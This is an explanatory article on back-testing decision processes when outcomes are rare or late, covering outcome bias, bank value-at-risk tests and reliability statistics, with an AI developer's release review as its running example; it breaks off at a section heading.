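# Testing decision processes against outcomes that are rare or late: back-tests and their limits

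## What does it mean to test a decision process against outcomes?

A *codified decision process* is a procedure, fixed in writing or code, that turns given information into a decision and can be run again on other cases. Testing such a process against outcomes means comparing its decisions with what happened afterwards, to judge whether it did well, or better than a rival would have done. Banks, hospitals, weather services and aircraft engineers all run such tests. The tests work well when outcomes are plentiful and quick, but they are harder when the outcomes that matter are rare, come years after the decision, or never happen because the process prevented them.

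A bank's loss limit is almost entirely code. Every evening a model uses the bank's holdings and past prices to estimate the loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If that loss is above a set ceiling, traders must sell. A treatment rule in medicine may be a single line, such as "treat when the probability of cancer is 20% or more". An AI developer's release review is often less fully specified. A company might release a model only if it passes a listed set of evaluations and certain monitors are running, with a committee deciding the doubtful cases. The review is one part of a *safety pipeline*, the sequence of evaluations, release decisions, monitors and responses that a developer applies to a model. Nobody can rerun the committee's judgment calls, so only the written part of the review can be tested in the strict sense.

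A decision process must stay fixed from case to case to have a track record. As its results accumulate, the luck in individual cases starts to average out. An evaluator can also test a repeatable rule on a case from ten years ago while withholding the outcome, whereas a committee that decides one of its old cases again cannot forget how it ended. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) cites a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in which people who had learned an outcome overestimated how probable it had looked to others beforehand, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

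Evaluators can test a fixed process in several ways. In a *back-test*, they run it on past cases, using only the information available at the time, and score its decisions against the outcomes now known. In a *forward test*, they freeze the process first and score it only on outcomes that occur afterwards. In a *simulation*, they generate artificial events and score its decisions on them.

### Good decisions and good results

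A decision can turn out well or badly whether it was sound or careless. One of Baron and Hershey's cases illustrates this with numbers.

A woman has a 5% chance of having a curable cancer. That 5% is the *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the outcome of interest occurs. She and her physician have agreed to treat immediately only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray detects 80% of cancers. The other 20% are *misses*, cancers that the X-ray does not show. The X-ray also comes back positive for 20% of women without cancer, and each of those results is a *false alarm*. Among 1,000 such women, 50 have cancer, and the X-ray flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 healthy women. Of the 230 women with positive results, 40 have cancer, so a positive result would put her probability at about 17%, still below the threshold. Since no result could justify immediate treatment, and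 the X-ray costs money and carries some danger, the sound decision is to skip it.

Baron and Hershey gave 41 people several versions of this story and asked them to rate the quality of the physician's thinking from −30 to 30. In every version the woman went without immediate treatment. The mean ratings fall into a two-by-two table:

| | Good luck: no cancer | Bad luck: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decision: no X-ray | −1.0 | −9.3 |
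| Unsound decision: X-ray, with a negative result | 16.8 | 11.2 |

Along each row the decision stays the same and only the luck changes, yet the rating drops by 8.3 points where the physician skipped the X-ray and by 5.6 where the physician ordered it. Down each column, the raters strongly preferred ordering the X-ray, which was the unsound decision. The physician who reasoned correctly but was unlucky received the lowest rating. In this case, people go wrong if they judge a procedure by its results or by how diligent it looks.

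### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey called the drop along the rows *outcome bias*. It occurs when someone judging a decision knows everything the decision-maker knew but still lets the result change their judgment of it.

Baron and Hershey's best-known case concerns a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated this and other medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Each student saw both endings, spaced well apart in a list of 15 cases. The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Baron and Hershey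 asked the last eight students afterwards whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven had also rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

The bias also affected whom people would trust with their own money. In another experiment, a fellow student drew cards from two decks, and a red card won $20 for both the student and the participant. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the make-up of the other. The student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. Yet the losing student had reasoned better, because the first black card was a reason to leave the unknown deck, whereas the winning student left it after a red card had suggested it was good.

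The earlier study tested only twenty students, and seeing both endings may have shown them what was being tested. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. They registered their main hypotheses in advance and showed each person only one ending. The decision was identical in every version, with an 8% risk of death. Participants rated the physician's choice 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after failure. The 44 participants who said the outcome should not count also gave higher ratings after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96), as in the earlier study, though this group was small. Most participants thought a judge *should* take the outcome into account, so their ratings seem to reflect a deliberate standard more than a mistake.

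A larger sample shows a similar gap, but the two versions of the case differed in risk as well as outcome. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports responses to a version of the bypass case from 2,058 people in the United States. They rated the physician's decision 1.66 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. When the same people answered again about four weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The success version gave the risk of death as 8% and the failure version gave it as 2%, so respondents gave the lower rating to the safer operation. The gap therefore probably understates the effect of the outcome alone. The figures from Aiyer and colleagues measure that effect more cleanly.

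Toubia and colleagues also had a language model answer in the persona of each respondent. These simulated respondents approved of the operation under both endings, and their approval did not differ significantly between the two. They were not necessarily better judges than the humans. Only 4% of them refused a risky vaccine in another question, compared with about 45% of the humans, so a general trust in medicine could explain both results.

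### The case for judging results anyway

Baron and Hershey allow that outcomes are still fair evidence in two situations. In the first, the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, so a bad result suggests that the decision-maker had, or should have had, some warning. In the second, there is a run of similar decisions, and each result is evidence about the odds in the next case, as each card is with the unknown deck. When the process is codified, the first kind of evidence loses most of its value, because an evaluator who has kept the inputs can look up the information it used. The second kind becomes more valuable, because the process applies the same rule to every case.

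A further reason to test against outcomes is that judging a process on its merits requires probabilities, which come from earlier outcomes. In the X-ray case, the verdict that the X-ray was pointless rested on a base rate of 5%, which somebody had to learn by counting cancers. Suppose the true figure for women like this one is 10%. Of 1,000 women, 100 have cancer and the X-ray flags 80 of them, along with 180 of the 900 who are healthy. A positive result then means a 31% probability of cancer, well above the threshold, and skipping the X-ray may be a mistake. A physician could follow the original reasoning perfectly and be wrong with every patient, and inspecting the reasoning alone would not reveal the error.

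Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, separates the two questions using the example of a system that sends each insurance claim either to ordinary handling or to a specialist. An evaluator can ask whether the system's choices agree with outcomes or experts' labels, and also whether they combine probabilities and preferences as a stated standard requires, for instance by picking the option with the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities). Helzner argues for testing consistency with a standard partly on practical grounds, since the cost of a claim may not be known for months or years, and a label may record only what one reviewer thought at the time. But this test checks only how the system uses its probabilities, so a system with the wrong probabilities can still pass.

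Organisations face the same choice when they hold staff to account. They can judge people on how they reached a decision (*process accountability*) or on what came of it (*outcome accountability*). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews the laboratory research, most of which favours process accountability. People who expected to explain their method were less inclined to keep putting money into failing projects, searched for information more thoroughly, and gave better-calibrated probabilities (events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time). However, in the three studies in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, process accountability consistently improved judgment in simple tasks, but the benefit did not carry over to more complex ones, where people have to consider cues in combination.

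Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results transfer to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants under process accountability did not know which methods their evaluators approved of, so their safest course was to think hard and consider several sides. Employees usually do know, and can satisfy their evaluators by following the approved methods. If those methods are defective, employees will follow them anyway and have an excuse when they fail. The experimenters may also have unintentionally treated the two groups differently. They typically invited the process group to an interview about its thinking, which is a mark of respect, while in several studies the outcome group got only a bonus for correct answers.

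The point about known standards applies strongly to codified processes, because everybody can see the approved steps of a written procedure. An auditor can confirm that a release committee ran every evaluation on its list. But to find out whether the list contains the right evaluations, somebody has to look at what happened to the models the committee released.

### Some terms for measuring outcomes

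Judging a decision by what happened is difficult because evaluators usually see only the outcome of the option that was chosen. A *counterfactual outcome* is what would have followed from a decision that nobody took. If a physician operates and the patient dies, no one observes how long the patient would have lived without the operation. Baron and Hershey used monetary gambles in one of their experiments partly because they could tell participants what the other option would have paid. The bias appeared there too. Participants rated a choice more highly when the rejected option turned out to have paid badly. Outside such gambles, evaluators have to estimate counterfactual outcomes.

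A *confidence interval* shows how uncertain an estimate from a limited number of cases is. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. Baron and Hershey's average gap of 0.70, from 20 students, has a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 1.06, calculated from the test statistic they report. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation of the gap, but the true effect could easily be 50% smaller or larger than the estimate.

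Many processes produce a probability before they produce a decision, and a *scoring rule* grades that probability once the outcome is known. The most common is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives each of 100 women a 5% chance of cancer and 5 of them turn out to have it, the 5 who are ill contribute (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 each and the 95 who are healthy contribute (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 each, for an average of 0.0475. The rule rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 5% can expect the best score by saying 5%. But when the event is rare, a useless forecast can score almost as well as a useful one. A forecaster who gave every woman a 0% chance of cancer would average 0.05.

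A Brier score also doesn't measure how bad each kind of error is, which a decision has to take into account. The woman's 20% threshold reflects how she weighs the two errors. At exactly 20%, treating her carries an 80% chance of a needless treatment, and waiting carries a 20% chance of leaving a cancer to grow. If she is indifferent between the two, she counts a delayed cancer treatment as four times as bad as a needless one. Somebody who weighed the errors differently would grade the same decisions differently, even with the same outcomes.

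### A running example

Suppose an AI developer's release review clears 200 deployments a year, where a deployment is one model put to one use. Under the old rules, 1% of cleared deployments lead to a severe incident. The safety team has written new rules and claims they halve that rate. Incidents come to light 18 months after release on average. These figures are invented to keep the later arithmetic simple.

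In this example, the base rate is 1% of cleared deployments under the old rules. A miss is a deployment that the reviewers cleared and that went on to cause a severe incident. A false alarm is one that they blocked although it would have done no harm. The developer has no record of which blocked deployments were false alarms, because a blocked deployment never runs. The claim under test is about the rules, and the developer's managers want to know whether it is true before they must choose next year's rules.

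## How is a back-test carried out?

A back-test has seven steps. The evaluator freezes the rule, establishes what information was available on each past date, runs the rule on that information, matches each decision to its outcome, scores the results, compares the score with a simple baseline, and reports the uncertainty. A mistake at any step can make a poor process look good. The test that banking supervisors apply to large banks' trading-risk models is a good example because the supervisors have written down almost every detail of it.

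### Value-at-risk

A bank bases its limit on *value-at-risk*, or VaR, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only a stated share of the time. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $7 million should lose more than that on an average of 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days.

One way to calculate VaR is to assume that daily profits and losses follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero. In such a distribution, 1% of results lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a bank whose daily results have a standard deviation of $3 million has a 99% VaR of 2.33 × 3, or about $7 million. Another way is *historical simulation*. The bank takes the price changes from each of the last 500 days, for example, calculates the profit or loss each would cause on its present holdings, and ranks the results. The fifth-largest loss is roughly the 99% VaR. Both methods assume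 that future price changes will resemble past ones.

Supervisors test these models because a bank that uses its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold can hold less if the model understates its risk. The rule now in force is *Internal models approach*, by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. The committee postponed the rule's effective date to January 2023, but it binds banks only where national authorities have adopted it.

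### Freezing the rule and reconstructing the past

The evaluator first writes down the rule, the scoring method and the pass mark, and does not change them after seeing the score. If an analyst finds nine bad days, lengthens the model's data window and then finds only four, the improvement may be luck, and that risk grows with the number of versions tried. The Basel rules set the 99% level, the one-day horizon and the pass marks for every bank, but each bank builds its own model, and if it replaces that model in June, the year's score combines results from two models.

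The second step is to establish what anyone could have known on each date. If information from after the decision date enters the test, the test suffers from look-ahead leakage. Suppose a bank's daily results have a standard deviation of $1 million until the end of June and $3 million from July. An analyst who uses only data up to 30 June gets a VaR of about $2.3 million. Losses will exceed that figure on about 22% of days in early July, until the model catches up. An analyst who estimates one standard deviation from the whole year gets about $2.2 million, which gives a VaR of $5.2 million. Losses exceed that on only 4% of July days. The second model appears to perform much better, but nobody could have built it in July because it uses data from later in the year. Data suppliers also correct old prices, so a database downloaded today may contain figures that nobody had at the time.

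The supervisors' test mostly avoids leakage because the bank calculates each VaR before the day's result is known. This makes it closer to a forward test, although bankers call it a back-test. Leakage is a greater risk with a new model. To get the model approved, a bank must submit a year of back-test results, and unless it ran the new model alongside the old one for that year, it has to reconstruct the forecasts after the results are known.

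Next, the evaluator runs the rule on every case in the period. Leaving out awkward cases would spoil the test, since a bank's systems may well fail on chaotic days, when large losses are also more likely. The Basel Committee counts a day as a failure whenever the bank cannot produce either the VaR or the day's profit or loss. Under the main exemption, a bank may disregard a failure caused by a risk that its model cannot properly cover, if it already holds more capital against that risk than it lost that day and the supervisor does not object.

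### Attaching outcomes and scoring them

A back-test must compare each forecast with the outcome it was meant to predict. A VaR calculated on Monday evening covers the bank's holdings at that moment, but Tuesday's reported profit or loss also includes the results of trades made on Tuesday. Suppose the VaR is $7 million, Monday's holdings lose $8 million, and the traders make $2 million on new deals. The bank's reported loss is $6 million, which is below the VaR even though the loss on the holdings exceeded it. New trades can also produce a large loss that the VaR was not meant to predict.

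Banks must calculate two results each day. The *actual* result includes the day's trading, and the *hypothetical* result is the gain or loss the bank would have made if it had kept the previous evening's holdings. Both leave out fees and commissions, since steady fee income could mask a faulty model. A day on which the loss exceeds the value-at-risk (VaR) is an *exception*. The bank counts exceptions separately for the two results and reports the larger total, so a bank with four actual and seven hypothetical exceptions reports seven.

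At the scoring step, the danger is that the score misses the failures that matter. A loss of $7.1 million and a loss of $70 million each add one to a count of exceptions. Under the original version of the rule, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors were to be more concerned about losses far above the VaR. The Committee now bases capital requirements on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst part of the distribution, but the back-test still uses VaR.

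The count over 250 days puts a bank in one of three zones, and each zone has consequences for its capital. The supervisor applies a multiplier to the capital figure that comes from the bank's model:

- With 0 to 4 exceptions, the bank is in the green zone and its multiplier stays at 1.50.
- With 5 to 9, it is in the amber zone, and the multiplier rises through 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 and 1.92.
- With 10 or more, it is in the red zone. The supervisor automatically raises the multiplier to 2.00 or may forbid the bank to use the model.

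The bank with seven exceptions has a multiplier of 1.83, 22% above the green level. The increases roughly match the amount by which VaR appears to be understated. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, so the bank's "99%" VaR seems to be only a 98% VaR. If results are normally distributed, a 99% VaR is about 13% larger than a 98% VaR, and the multiplier for five exceptions, 1.70, is 13% above the green level of 1.50. The Basle Committee acknowledged that real losses often have fatter tails than a normal distribution, which would call for larger increases.

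Under the 1996 framework, a bank in the amber zone should hold more capital unless it can show that its model is sound. The bank has to explain each exception. It may find that an overseas office reported its positions incorrectly, that the model treats some instruments too crudely, that markets moved unusually far, or that traders lost money on new positions during the day. Errors in the basic workings of the model are generally the most serious.

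### Comparing with a simple baseline

A bank with no exceptions in a quiet year may have an excellent model, or it may have reported a VaR too large for any ordinary loss to exceed. Running a simple baseline on the same days helps distinguish the two cases. Without one, an evaluator may credit the process for an easy year or blame it for a year when every method failed. The Basel zones compare each bank only with the 1% target, so researchers have had to supply the baselines.

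O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared the VaRs of several large banks with alternatives they estimated directly from the banks' trading revenues. Before the financial crisis, the banks' VaRs were highly conservative, and all the alternatives were more accurate. During the crisis, the banks had too many exceptions, which came in clusters. The best alternatives in that period were GARCH models, which raise their estimate of volatility after large market moves and lower it as markets calm down. The GARCH models had fewer exceptions and no clustering. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found that the banks' VaRs were overly conservative again after the crisis.

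A fairly standard method did better in the same markets, so the banks could not blame all their exceptions on an unforeseeable crisis. The researchers chose their alternatives after the crisis, which could have favoured methods known to do well. But GARCH models date from the 1980s, so the banks could have used them. Supervisors who looked only at the number of exceptions before the crisis would have seen nothing wrong.

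### How uncertain is the verdict?

The last step is to report the uncertainty. The usual mistake is to treat the observed rate as the true rate. For example, seven exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2.8%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.1% to 5.7%.

If every day has the same probability *p* of an exception, and days are independent of each other, the number of exceptions follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*), where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For an accurate model, *p* is 0.01, so the chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The chances of one, two, three and four exceptions are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These five chances add up to 89.2%, so an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of having five or more exceptions and leaving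 the green zone.

Now suppose the true rate is 2%, twice what it should be. The chances of zero to four exceptions are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%. They add up to 43.9%, so the test misses this faulty model almost as often as it catches it. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives these probabilities and those for worse models, from which the chance of landing in each zone follows:

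| Zone | Accurate model (1% of days) | Faulty model (2%) | Worse model (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green: 0–4 exceptions | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber: 5–9 exceptions | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red: 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

Moving the boundary would reduce one error and increase the other. If amber started at seven exceptions, only 1.4% of accurate models would fall outside the green zone, but 76.4% of models with a 2% exception rate would stay in it. The Basel Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off keeps both errors low.

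The meaning of an amber or red result also depends on how common faulty models are. Suppose that out of 100 banks, 90 have accurate models and 10 have models with a 2% exception rate. About 10 of the accurate models and 6 of the faulty ones will leave the green zone in a year. Most of the flagged banks would then have accurate models, which is a good reason to ask a bank for more information before concluding that its model is faulty.

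### Kupiec's test

A zone is a coarse summary, and its boundaries assume a target of 1% over 250 days. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a more general test, which Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, sets out. It is a *likelihood-ratio test*, meaning that it compares how probable the data are under two assumptions. One is that the true exception rate equals the target *p*. The other is that it equals the observed rate *q*, which is the number of exceptions *x* divided by the number of days *T*. The statistic is:

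LR = 2 × ln[ ((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))^(*T* − *x*) × (*q* / *p*)^*x* ]

For the bank with seven exceptions, *q* is 0.028. The expression in square brackets is (0.972/0.99)^243 × (0.028/0.01)^7, or about 15.6, so seven exceptions are about 15.6 times as probable at a rate of 2.8% as at 1%. The test statistic is twice the natural logarithm of this ratio, or 5.50. In large samples an accurate model gives a statistic above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects this model.

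Five exceptions give a test statistic of 1.96, which is too low for rejection, although the bank would already be in the amber zone. Ten exceptions give 12.95, which is high enough. Kupiec's test can also reject a model for being too cautious, whereas the Basel multiplier never penalises a bank for having too few exceptions. As Campbell points out, the formula is undefined at zero exceptions because it contains the logarithm of zero. Statisticians usually set 0^0 to 1, which gives 5.03 and leads to rejection. But an accurate model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years, so with one year of data the test rejects an accurate model about 9.5% of the time, rather than the nominal 5%.

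The test also often misses faulty models. Campbell reports Kupiec's calculation that one year of data gives only a 65% chance of detecting a bank whose true exception rate is 3%. If its results were normally distributed, such a bank would hold about 20% too little capital. Two years of data raise the chance of detection to about 90%, but a faulty model may then run for two years before anyone notices.

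### Exceptions that come in clusters

Both the zones and Kupiec's test use only the total number of exceptions. Suppose a bank has four exceptions in a year, all on consecutive days. It stays in the green zone, and Kupiec's statistic is about 0.8. Yet its model took at least four days to react to a change in the market, and four unexpected losses in a row may harm the bank more than the same losses spread over the year.

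*Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) presents tests that can detect this. If a model responds properly to market conditions, an exception yesterday should not make one today more likely. The best-known version, the Markov test, compares the exception rate on days that follow an exception with the rate on days that follow an ordinary day. In the March example, three of the four days that follow an exception are also exceptions (75%). Only one of the 245 days that follow an ordinary day is an exception (0.4%). A likelihood-ratio test of whether the two rates are equal gives about 23.5, far above the same threshold of 3.84. A joint version tests whether both rates also equal the 1% target.

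The Markov test compares only neighbouring days, so it would miss a model whose exceptions tended to come a week apart. Campbell describes a later test based on the time between exceptions. In one simulated setting, this test detected a faulty model 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the Markov test.

Clustering also makes the error rates in the table above less reliable, because they assume that days are independent. When markets change suddenly, a bank may have ten exceptions in a few weeks, all for the same reason, and together these are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The Basle Committee allowed that supervisors might, very rarely, treat such a run more leniently than ten separate failures.

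### Why this case is favourable

Even with these weaknesses, a VaR model is unusually easy to test. First, there is an outcome every trading day, measured in money, so even an ordinary day carries some information. An evaluator can check whether losses exceed the 95% VaR on 5% of days and the 90% VaR on 10%, which gives more events to count. In Campbell's simulations, adding these levels raised the chance of detecting a crude model from 25.5% to 33.3%. Second, the outcome is known the next day. Third, the forecast hardly affects the outcome. A large bank that sells to get under its limit may push prices down, but the market mostly moves regardless of what the bank's model predicted. The hypothetical result also shows what happened to the same holdings the forecast covered.

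The test covers only the forecast, but the bank's decision process also includes the ceiling on VaR and the order to sell when VaR exceeds it. Even a perfect record of exceptions would not show whether a different ceiling would have served the bank better.

For a treatment rule such as the 20% cancer threshold, the first condition can hold because a large hospital may see enough patients. The second fails because a recurrence or death may come years later. The third fails because treatment is meant to change the outcome, so the hospital never sees what would have happened under the other choice.

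All three conditions fail in the AI release review from the running example. The developer can expect only two severe incidents a year under the old rules. That is close to the bank's 2.5 exceptions, but a deployment without an incident provides much less information than an ordinary day's profit or loss. Incidents also come to light long after release, and a blocked deployment produces no outcome. The developer's question is also harder to answer, because it has to test the safety team's claim to have halved a 1% rate, while a year of daily results often fails to show even that a bank's exception rate is double what it should be.

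## How many outcomes does a verdict need?

Suppose the AI developer in the running example adopts the new rules, clears 200 deployments in a year, waits for the late reports to come in, and finds no severe incidents. Under the old rules, with an incident rate of 1%, the chance of such a clean year was 0.99^200, or 13%. If the new rules halve the rate, as the safety team believes, the chance is 37%. A clean year is therefore 2.7 times as probable if the team is right, so it is some evidence for the new rules, but it could easily be luck.

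### The rule of three

A record with no incidents excludes high incident rates. The upper limit is the rate *p* at which a record this good would have a 5% chance. If *n* cases are independent and each has probability *p* of an incident, the chance of no incidents is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is close to −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. The upper limit is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that zero events do not mean zero risk.

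After 200 deployments without an incident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate is 1.5%. The record is therefore compatible with the old rate of 1%, and even with the new rules having made incidents 50% more common.

The same formula gives the number of clean cases needed for a given ceiling. *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) explains how animal facilities use it to check for disease. Staff test a set number of animals and accept that the infection rate is below the ceiling only if none is infected. A ceiling of 1% takes 299 clean cases, and a ceiling of 0.1% takes 2,995. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the second figure for software that might wrongly flag human writing as AI-generated.

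The developer would reach 299 deployments in a year and a half. But if the true rate is 0.5%, the chance that all 299 are free of incidents is 22%, according to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026). The safety team would probably see an incident within those 299 deployments, even though its claim is correct. To exclude a 1% rate, a plan would need 473 deployments if it allowed for one incident and 628 if it allowed for two.

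The team must choose its plan before it sees the results. If it restarts the count after every incident and stops at the first run of 299 clean deployments, it will eventually get such a run whatever the incident rate. With a true rate of 1%, that would take about 1,900 deployments on average, so rules that changed nothing would pass within ten years.

The cases must also be independent. Suppose the 200 deployments are ten uses each of 20 models, and a flaw in a model causes incidents in all ten of its uses. The developer then has only 20 independent cases, and a year without incidents leaves an upper limit of 14% on the share of models with such a flaw.

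### Comparing two sets of rules

The safety team claims to have halved the incident rate, so the managers need to compare the new rules with the old ones. Suppose the developer clears equal numbers of deployments under each. If the rules make no difference, each incident is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance that five incidents all fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6%. With six it is 3%. So even if no incidents occurred under the new rules, the difference would not pass the usual 5% test until six had occurred under the old ones, which takes about three years.

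A halved rate will rarely produce a perfect record, so the comparison needs many more cases. Two error rates determine how many. The *significance level* is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and the *power* is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. With a significance level of 5% and power of 80%, the number of cases needed under each set of rules is approximately:

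*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for the two error rates. The square brackets contain the variance of a single outcome under each set of rules, and the denominator is the squared difference to be detected. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, *n* is about 4,700. At 200 deployments a year, the developer would need about 23 years under each set of rules.

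| Rates to tell apart | Deployments under each set of rules | Years under each set | Expected incidents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 2 | 65 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 23 | 70 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 235 | 70 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 1,060 | 5 | 12 |

The first three rows describe a halving, and each needs 65 to 70 incidents. Deployments without incidents add little information and mostly lengthen the time needed to collect enough incidents. The last row is a rougher approximation because it involves so few incidents, but it shows that a large improvement becomes visible much sooner.

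A long record under the old rules would help only up to a point. Even if the developer knew the old rate exactly, it would need about 2,600 deployments under the new rules, or 13 years. By then its models and their uses would be very different, and the rules would probably have changed too.

### Reliability too high to test

The numbers are much larger for equipment that must almost never fail. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software whose probability of failure over a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10^−9, or one in a billion. Software does not wear out, so it fails when an input triggers a fault in its design. If such inputs arrive at random, software that just meets the requirement fails once in 10^10 hours on average. The average wait for one failure would be about 1.1 million years when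 testing one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Butler and Finelli conclude that measuring a failure rate of 10^−8 per hour takes more than 10^8 hours of testing. By the rule of three, it takes 3 × 10^8 hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the earlier paper was prompted by a requirement for a failure probability below 10^−9 per hour or per cycle. At that hourly rate, the rule of three gives 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

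A test without failures is weak evidence about a period much longer than the test. Suppose an engineer treats every failure rate as equally plausible before testing, and the software then runs for *t* hours without a failure. The chance that it will survive another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is 50%, but the chance of surviving another million is about 0.1%.

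Butler and Finelli also examined one apparent shortcut among several, which is to remove bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, a program's probability of failing on an input fell from 98% after programmers removed one bug to 0.08% after they removed six. On that trend, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

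Another shortcut is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. Suppose each version fails on one execution in a million. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on only three executions in a trillion, and at one execution a second the system has about a 10^−8 chance of failing in an hour. If they are not, that chance could be as high as about 1%. Knight and Leveson tested independence by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

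For more reliable programs, even a very long test is unlikely to reveal the overlap. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, a given pair of versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the pair actually fails together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. The same problem affects a safety pipeline with several monitors. Multiplying the monitors' miss rates gives a very small number, but this is the chance that they all miss only if their misses are independent.

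### What prior evidence buys

Engineers rarely start from ignorance, however. They may have inspected a design, proved parts of the code correct, or watched a similar system run for years. Bayesian methods let them use such evidence to assign probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test (the *prior*), then update those probabilities with the test results. But most of the resulting confidence can come from a convenient choice of prior rather than from the evidence.

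Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to reduce that danger. The engineer states only what the earlier evidence supports and assumes the worst about the rest of the prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to autonomous vehicles, but acknowledges that failure-free operation alone could not demonstrate the reliability some systems need.

Suppose she is willing to say, with probability θ, that the failure rate is no higher than ε. She wants to be 95% confident that it is no higher than a looser limit *p*. The least favourable prior consistent with her statement puts all of θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*. After *n* independent cases without a failure, her confidence is therefore at least:

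θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

In the running example, ε is the claimed rate of 0.5% and *p* is the old rate of 1%. The number of clean deployments needed depends heavily on how confident the evaluator is at the start:

| Prior confidence that the rate is 0.5% or lower | Clean deployments needed for 95% confidence that it is 1% or lower |
|---|---|
| 50% | 585 |
| 80% | 310 |
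| 90% | 149 |
| 95% | 0 |

With 90% prior confidence, the developer needs half of the 299 deployments that the rule of three requires. With 50%, it needs almost twice the 299, because the method assumes the worst. The method therefore saves testing only when the prior evidence is strong, and the managers would have to ask what justified the 90%. If the evidence is a set of laboratory evaluations, somebody has to show that systems that did well in them have had low incident rates in use.

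One incident can undo the benefit, because the least favourable prior can then put all of θ at a failure rate of exactly zero, which the incident rules out. The guaranteed confidence falls to zero unless the engineer has also committed herself to a minimum failure rate above zero.

The reply to Butler and Finelli therefore holds only under certain conditions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing that driverless cars need to a feasible amount, but the software tested has to be the same version that the claim covers. The method also has to account for related failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites later work that extends the method to tests that may be correlated.

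### Driverless cars

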